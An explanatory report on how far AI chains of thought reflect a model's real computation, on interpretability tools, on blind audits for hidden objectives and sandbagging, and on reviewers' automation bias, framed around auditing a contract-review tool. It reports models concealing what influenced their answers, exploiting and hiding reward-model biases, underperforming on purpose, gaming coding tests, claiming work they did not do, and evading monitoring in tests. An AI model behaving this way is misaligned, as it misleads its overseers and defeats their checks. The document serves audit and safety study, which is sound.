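Researchers test written reasoning by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, because they can't simply compare the text with the model's internal computation. In a hint test, they ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful record should mention it. Other tests alter the reasoning. If researchers delete half of the steps and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need those steps.

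In an early hint test, described in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written explanations never mentioned the pattern but gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers.

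In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. They cut each chain off after every sentence and asked for an answer straight away. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Written reasoning did not raise the model's accuracy on the easiest science questions, which was already 96% without it, but it raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%.

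In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the first model's written reasoning, and the first model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those people owned at least four. When the inserted sentence changed the 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option, so in that case it was clearly using the written reasoning.

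Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the model was using something other than the text's meaning. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and replacing it with rows of dots brought no improvement, so the meaning seemed to help. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, in which case the model's answer could change because the text is strange rather than because the deleted step mattered.

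### Measurements on reasoning models

The chains in Lanham's experiments averaged four sentences. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write far more, often thousands of words. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so a longer chain is not evidence of faithful reasoning. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

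Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 70% of these cases, with rates ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56% and 81%.

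How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged it in 79% of cases when the answer was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but in only 54% when it was attributed to a Stanford professor. The rate was lowest, at 36%, when the answer was presented as one the model itself had given in an earlier conversation. Audit files contain many similar cues. A folder may contain last year's conclusion on the same contract, and the instructions given to the tool may include what the partner expects to find.

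A firm that files only the final answer will probably lose much of the evidence of what influenced it. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 29% of the answers that followed. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. That may go too far, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

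These percentages depend heavily on the test, and researchers have given DeepSeek-R1 at least four versions of it. James Chua and Owain Evans (2025) used hints in the prompt, while Cornish and Rogers used 445 logic puzzles with both harmful and helpful hints.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Share of hints acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% |
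| Young, keywords and a panel of three models | 95% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | 95% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | under 2% |

Young suggests that his figure is higher than Chen's because his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. An audit firm would therefore have to run the test with its own prompts and the kinds of cues its files contain, rather than rely on a published figure for a model's faithfulness.

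In practice, the first half of the test may be enough. The firm could run the tool on a few hundred contracts with known answers, once unchanged and once with a note saying that last year's auditors found no such clause. If the answers change, the firm knows that the note influences the tool and can remove such notes from the input, whether or not the written reasoning mentions them.

### Contradictions without planted hints

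Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. They asked 15 leading models, and one model without the usual further training, each question ten times.

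Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of them it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When the places were reversed, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, this time incorrectly. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable until it is compared with the other, because the first relies on the kind of comparison that the second rejects.

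Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small reasoning budget, on 0.04%, or two pairs. They acknowledge that a question's wording might affect which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning could genuinely follow from different facts. However, they also found traces of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

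Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks very unfaithful in Chen's test and almost perfectly faithful in this one. The results are compatible because Chen counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin counted all pairs, and on most of them the model had no strong bias to conceal. If a tool usually answers from the contract itself, its reasoning may usually be a fair account of how it reached its answer. But a reviewer wants to find the cases where something else decided the answer, and in most of those the reasoning may leave out the cause.

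An auditor can use the same method by asking the tool, in separate runs, whether a contract lets the customer reject the goods after delivery and whether the sale is final on delivery. For most contracts, the two answers should be opposite. If both are yes, at least one chain of thought contains an error, and a person should read the contract.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found chains of thought that reached the right answer to hard mathematics problems through an unacknowledged illogical step. When the researchers showed the same model that step in a separate run, it classified the step as illogical. A reviewer who treats the text as an argument and checks each step would find this fault even though the answer is right.

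### Is an omission the same as a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful text from incomplete text. A model computes many things in parallel, so any readable account must leave most of them out. The hint might also change the reasoning without being mentioned in it, much as a colleague's remark can lead someone to the right clause without appearing in their notes.

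The researchers first repeated the usual result on three small models, whose written reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then ran two other tests on the same chains of reasoning. One replaced the whole chain with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the chain had affected those answers. The other test made the model unlearn single steps. For one model, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

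Zaman and Srivastava also generated many reasoning chains for the same question. With 16 chains, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in data labels or in marks beside the right option, generating more chains made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is selective reporting, though they don't claim that every chain is faithful.

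This is a good objection to calling the texts fabricated, but it is less useful to an auditor. The file usually contains one chain, not 16, and a cause left out only through compression is still missing from it. The experiments support using the text to identify some of what influenced an answer. They give no reason to conclude that a folder name had no influence because the text doesn't mention it.

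Barez and colleagues argue that the gap between a model's written reasoning and its actual computation has more basic causes. A language model can reach one result by several internal routes at once, for instance by recalling that 12 × 12 is 144 while also computing the square root, but the text presents a single sequence of steps. If one route fails, another can take over, which would explain why deleting a written step often doesn't change the answer. Researchers who examined a model's internals found that it added two numbers by a different method from the one it described. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training scores a chain of thought by the answer it leads to, so a model can succeed without following the steps it writes down. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), another group found that training on correct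 answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

To estimate how often researchers overlook the problem, Barez and colleagues also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. It identified 217 that relied on the text as a true account of a model's computation. The first version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), had reported 244. The corrected figures were 14 of 35 papers for medical AI and 3 of 13 for law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to show much. They recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but requiring separate tests before anyone relies on one as an explanation.

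### When a model needs to write things down

There is a good argument against this scepticism when the task is hard. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division on paper, so the text is part of the computation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that in the best case this text could serve as a kind of log of the model's thoughts, but describes making such logs faithful and complete as difficult.

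Lanham's results fit this reply. The model relied on its written reasoning far more for algebra than for school science, and in a separate addition test, it relied on that reasoning more when there were more numbers to add. Larger models relied on it less. On seven of the eight question sets, writing out the reasoning changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion.

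Even then, a model may write some steps because it needs them and others only because it tends to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call these necessity and propensity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In a passage that Crouse (2025) quotes in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, they say it is unclear how much each contributes to making current models readable. Better answers don't show that a model relied on the content of its steps, because extra text can sometimes help simply by giving the model more room to compute. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which specially trained models benefited from meaningless filler, although Lanham's model did not.

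How much the contract tool needs its written reasoning probably varies within a single contract. Recognising a right of rejection in one clear clause is easy for a current model, which may well have reached the answer before writing its first sentence. Working out how much revenue moves when 14 deliveries have different acceptance dates takes many steps, so the written calculation is more likely to have produced the total. The firm can test this by asking for answers without any reasoning on contracts it has already checked. If accuracy drops sharply, the model needed the written reasoning, though it may not have used every step. If accuracy stays the same, the reasoning may still have had some influence. In Lanham's study, reasoning barely improved accuracy on a set of logic questions, but the model relied on its reasoning more for those questions than for any other set except algebra.

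### Current models write less of it down

The argument from necessity weakens as models improve, because they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Developers follow this closely because they use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. They call a model monitorable to the extent that a reader of its reasoning can detect such behaviour. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, since an incomplete text can still reveal a problem. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from several leading developers, described such monitoring as a promising but fragile opportunity.

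OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card as describing "a substantial decrease". OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions, and based its concerns largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. These findings are not evidence that Astra misreports its reading of a sales contract. But OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that go beyond reading its chain of thought, and an audit firm has little reason to trust that text more than the developer does.

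The design of future models may widen the gap. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" architecture, which passes text through the same layers several times, allowing more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which could lead to models whose reasoning people cannot read at all. In November, Inc. Russia described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, in which newer models increasingly solved hard tasks without writing out the steps. The study attributed this partly to greater ability, and partly to architecture, training and the wish to reduce computing costs.

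The same article mentions earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. An audit firm might reasonably accept the extra computing, provided the smaller model does as well as the stronger one in validation.

### What can go in the audit file

A firm can file the chain of thought as a list of claims to verify. For contract 212, the manager or a member of staff checks the content of clause 14.2 against the signed contract, the delivery date against the delivery note, and the end of the rejection period by counting the days, then records who checked each claim and what they found. They also look for anything the chain of thought leaves out, such as a later amendment. Once the manager has also written down why the clause affects the revenue, as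 ISA 230 requires for significant judgements, the flag no longer depends on whether the chain of thought was faithful.

Logs are stronger evidence of what the model did than its written reasoning. When a language model opens a file, searches a folder or runs a calculation, it sends other software a request, called a tool call. That software can record each request and its result at the time, without relying on the model's description. If the model writes in its chain of thought that it checked all three amendments but the log shows that it opened only one, the manager knows the statement is false. A log can also show that the software returned an empty page for a scanned appendix, so the model never received the text.

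A log does not show what the model did with a document after opening it. It can prove that a search was incomplete, but not that the model read every page with care, so the unflagged contracts still need sampling and validation. The firm should keep the log separate from the reasoning and have someone read the log before the model's account. A British government test of a model that checked another model's work gives some support for this order. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the checker missed fewer violations with the log of actions alone than with the full reasoning added, although the reasoning helped in other tests.

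The file should also contain the exact documents the model received, the prompt, the model version, and the full reasoning text if the supplier provides it (some release only a summary). The firm should label the reasoning text as output from the tool, not as "reasons for the flag", because no one has established that it shows why the tool raised the flag.

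## What can examining a model's internal workings add to a review?

A log shows which documents the contract tool opened, but not what the model did with them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find this out by studying the model's internal computations and working out which components do what. Researchers in this field mostly study activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while a model processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, activations differ from one contract to the next. For contract 212, the activations might show whether the model detected the right of rejection in clause 14.2 and whether that caused the flag.

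### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. To build one for rights of rejection, the firm could take 1,000 clauses that people have already labelled, run each through the model, and record the activations at one layer. If x is the list of activations for a clause, a linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that clauses with a right of rejection score above zero and other clauses score below zero. The firm then tests the probe on clauses it left out of training.

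If the probe is accurate, the activations at that layer contain information about rights of rejection, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably also detect which law firm drafted a contract, though that information may not affect the flag. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) therefore suggested checking whether the same kind of probe can also learn arbitrary labels. If it can, its accuracy on rights of rejection is weak evidence about the model.

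### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what its builder chose to look for. A list of everything the model represents would be more useful, but examining individual neurons doesn't produce one, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, where a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

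A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each a is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that pattern is present. The constant b is the same for every text. If x̂ is the sum on the right, training minimises

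‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The list may contain millions of directions, but for any one word nearly all of the a's are zero.

Researchers call these directions "features", which here means patterns inside the model rather than inputs such as the posting time of a journal entry. To label a feature, they collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. If the texts are all about returning goods, the label might be "right of return".

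A sensible label for a feature does not prove that the model has learned the concept. When Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, the resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. Saliency maps had a similar problem.

### Testing whether a feature affects the answer

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers change it and watch the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active as it did so. The researchers then suppressed these features and switched on features for California, which they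 had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento". This shows that the Texas step affected the original answer and that the model had not simply memorised the sentence.

One of their medical examples is closer to professional work. A patient who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and the model has to name one more symptom to ask about. When it named visual disturbances, features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model named loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A doctor could learn from this which diagnosis the model's suggestion was based on. In another case, a man was short of breath and the model suggested asking about chest pain.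 The researchers could not tell whether that suggestion came from comparing heart conditions or from a cruder rule. They warn that such studies do not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

### Attribution graphs and mental addition

An attribution graph traces the steps from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen and colleagues first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce, from a small number of active features, what the model's neurons compute. They run the prompt through this replacement and add an error term wherever it differs from the original. They then calculate how much each feature s contributes to each later feature t:

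contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between the two on this prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Finally, researchers group the remaining features by meaning and test their account with interventions in the original model.

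Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. They found two parallel paths, one of which estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit from what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to add through a separate process.

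A reviewer who treats the model's account as an argument would accept it, because the school method does give 95. But the account is wrong as a record of the computation, and it could mislead someone trying to predict the tool's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, while a bad estimate might be too high or too low.

The same techniques can sometimes show that a model reported work it did not do. In Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked a model for the cosine of a large number. The model wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

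### How much the methods leave out

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues built replacements for a smaller test model, and the best one predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding the easiest ones. The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. They can show that information moved from clause 14.2 to the answer, for example, but not why it came from that clause rather than clause 22.

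The work is also slow. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and *Applying Network Motif Analysis to Transformer Attribution* describes the analysis as still largely manual. At three hours each, 10,000 contracts would take 30,000 hours even if each were only a few dozen words long, whereas reading the actual contracts in full takes about 3,300 hours.

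Sparse autoencoders have done poorly against simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests and found that ordinary ones worked better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Their team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. If the firm already knows what it is looking for, it should start with an ordinary probe.

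A more basic difficulty for an audit file is that there is no accepted test of whether an explanation is complete. Once Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, whether or not it works the same way. Interventions are a better test, but they mostly check paths researchers have already found. Several explanations may also pass. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks and found many different circuits that each reproduced the same behaviour.

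### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a fault without knowing what it was. They gave a version of Claude a secret aim. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers and can have biases. The researchers trained Claude on invented documents about such biases, for instance a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

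Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. This is the best-known evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from only four teams, and the successful ones had two advantages at once. The training data described the biases in words, so a team could have found them by searching the documents, without examining the model's activations. A customer of a commercial model would rarely get that data.

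Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals. One feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when the same texts were not formatted as conversations. The model often added a verse about the poem it had just written, another supposed preference of reward models. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, which makes the relevant features much easier to recognise.

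Human teams can't repeat a search once they know the answer, so later tests use AI agents as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per attempt.

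With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They have a second model write many varied prompts, and none of them reads activations. Some of the prompts force the audited model to begin its answer with certain words or to write the user's next message. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession.

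Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but sometimes provided a good lead. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation as a topic. Another model wrote code that passed the tests without solving the programming problems. The autoencoder showed features for programming contests, but the agent did not work out what they meant. A human expert might have done better, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that develop on their own.

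Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another blind search, this one for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that query access was not enough to identify these models. Some other techniques, including sparse autoencoders and probes, looked promising, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming. A single team examined only ten models, so the study gives no detection rate that a reviewer could use.

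### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a cheaper way to read activations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at later points. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix for each layer ℓ:

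J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final the one at the end. To read a new activation h, they compute

softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

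In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and planted instructions in search results. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens output for a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" appeared for one trained to exploit reward models. During some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out bad behaviour that was otherwise absent. A developer could remove such representations to check whether a good test result depends on the model recognising the test.

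The method needs far less work per prompt than an attribution graph, and *J-Space*, a walk-through on the Hugging Face site, reproduces a small example on an open model. But the basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can't find "right of rejection". Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The lens also doesn't read most of the model's features, and the model can still write fluently and draw many inferences automatically when the features it does read are suppressed. So the folder name could have affected the flag on contract 212 even if "folder" never appeared in the list.

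### Ruling out improper factors

Suppose the manager wants to record that clause 14.2 contributed to the flag on contract 212. Someone with access to the model's activations could find the features that represent rights of rejection, suppress them, and see whether the flag disappears. If it does, and suppressing unrelated features by the same amount changes nothing, the manager has good evidence for the claim, even if much of the model's computation remains unexplained.

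Showing that nothing improper contributed is much harder. The evidence has to cover every factor that could have mattered, including ones nobody has thought of, and small factors can decide close cases. For example, suppose the tool flags a contract when its total score is above zero. The clause adds 2.0, an ambiguous amendment subtracts 2.2, and the folder name "revenue adjustments" adds 0.3. The total is 0.1, so the tool flags the contract. Without the folder name, the total would be −0.2 and the tool would not flag it. But the folder name accounts for less than 7% of the total influence on the score (0.3 out of 4.5), so a graph that leaves out the smallest 20% could easily omit it.

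An intervention that changes nothing is also only weak evidence that its target played no part, because another cause may be enough to trigger the flag, as under the OR rule for journal entries. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in the model with the planted aim. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "chocolate". The bias features contributed to that answer, but ordinary recipe features contributed more strongly, so someone who studied only the bias features would have missed most of the cause.

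*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model's internals could support a claim that the model does not do something. An auditor might worry that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no such information to act on. The argument is sound, but one classifier's failure does not show that every classifier would fail. The method also can't help with the folder name, because the model receives it as part of its input.

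The firm can delete folder names and notes about last year's findings from the input, but something else in the file may carry the same information, such as a cover sheet that last year's auditors added. Interpretability could help find these other sources. If a feature for audit adjustments is active on a contract that does not mention any, the firm should find out why, and it can test a suspected cause by changing the input.

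### Levels of access

Most of these techniques need more access than an ordinary customer gets. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access and take some of the names from software testing.

| Access | What the reviewer gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Query only (black box) | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, altered inputs |
| Partial (grey box) | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Also some measures of the model's uncertainty |
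| Remote (de facto white box) | Any analysis, run on the developer's servers | Probes, autoencoders, interventions, graphs, further training |
| Full weights (white box) | The model itself | The same, on the reviewer's own computers |
| Outside the box | Documentation, code, training data, internal test results | Method review |

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors mainly find the faults they think to look for. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, or train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

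*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on queries, treating query access as the necessary minimum and noting that query results are certain to reflect how the system behaves in practice. Findings about internals lack that certainty because they depend on a probe, a replacement model or someone's label for a feature. The results of *AuditBench* also suggest that clever queries can outperform today's internal tools. However, some of the best queries require the user to write the start of the system's answer, which commercial services do not always allow.

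The access the manager needs depends on the statement they want to support. To establish an error rate for 10,000 contracts, they only need to query a fixed version of the model and compare its answers with known ones. Showing that no improper factor played a part would require more access, and with present methods even full access would not be enough.

A firm that rents a commercial model generally gets query access and the developer's published documentation. Some services also provide token probabilities or let customers train the model further, but customers do not usually see activations or training data. A large firm could try to negotiate for more access. Casper and colleagues describe ways to provide it while the developer keeps control of the weights, such as remote analysis or a secure room on the developer's premises. They cite financial auditing as a precedent, since auditors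 already handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules. But they observe that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. An outside specialist with fuller access could report to many customers, provided the report states what access the specialist had and which methods they used.

The firm could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would also stop the model from changing without notice. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for some of these models, including the model used in *AuditBench*. The firm would need specialists, would usually still lack the training data, and would have to check that the model reads contracts well enough.

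With such a model, the most practical use of the internals may be to train a probe that predicts the tool's mistakes. The firm could train it on past contracts where people have found errors, then rank this year's 9,700 unflagged contracts by the predicted chance of a miss and read those with the highest chance first. The firm could validate the probe on contracts with known answers, like any other classifier, so nobody would need to understand why it works. The manager would still need to review a random sample of the rest to estimate an upper limit on the number of misses the probe did not catch.

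## Do human reviewers catch the errors of opaque systems, and do explanations help them?

Most of the checks described so far require a person to read something, such as a flagged contract, a sample of unflagged ones or the tool's written reasoning. They work only if that person recognises the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether people do, mostly by giving them advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong.

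### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the manager accepts a false flag. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not point it out, such as a clause in an unflagged contract. A review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes such errors to how people allocate their limited attention.

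People can also trust a machine too little. Accounting researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person. False alarms often cause people to neglect an otherwise useful tool.

Overall accuracy hides both problems, so some experiments report two rates. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI is right. The second is how often people keep their answer when they started out right and the AI is wrong. A good reviewer would score high on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

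### Experiments with older systems

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the AI was much more accurate than the people, who would have done even better by always following its advice. They therefore chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition.

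On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence beat both, at 89%. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as influential did not change accuracy significantly (88%). For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. On both tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

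Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a similar test with professionals. They showed 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Each clinician saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a model with a deliberate bias, such as giving patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations highlighting the regions of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

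| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and that gain could easily be due to chance. Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A reviewer can therefore miss a fault even when the explanation shows it.

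*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction. The additional gain from the map was not statistically significant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them with systems that predate today's language models. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people. A plausible reason is that people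 who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

The AI systems in these experiments are outdated. People's reactions to AI may have changed less, so the more recent studies are a useful comparison.

### Doctors with language models

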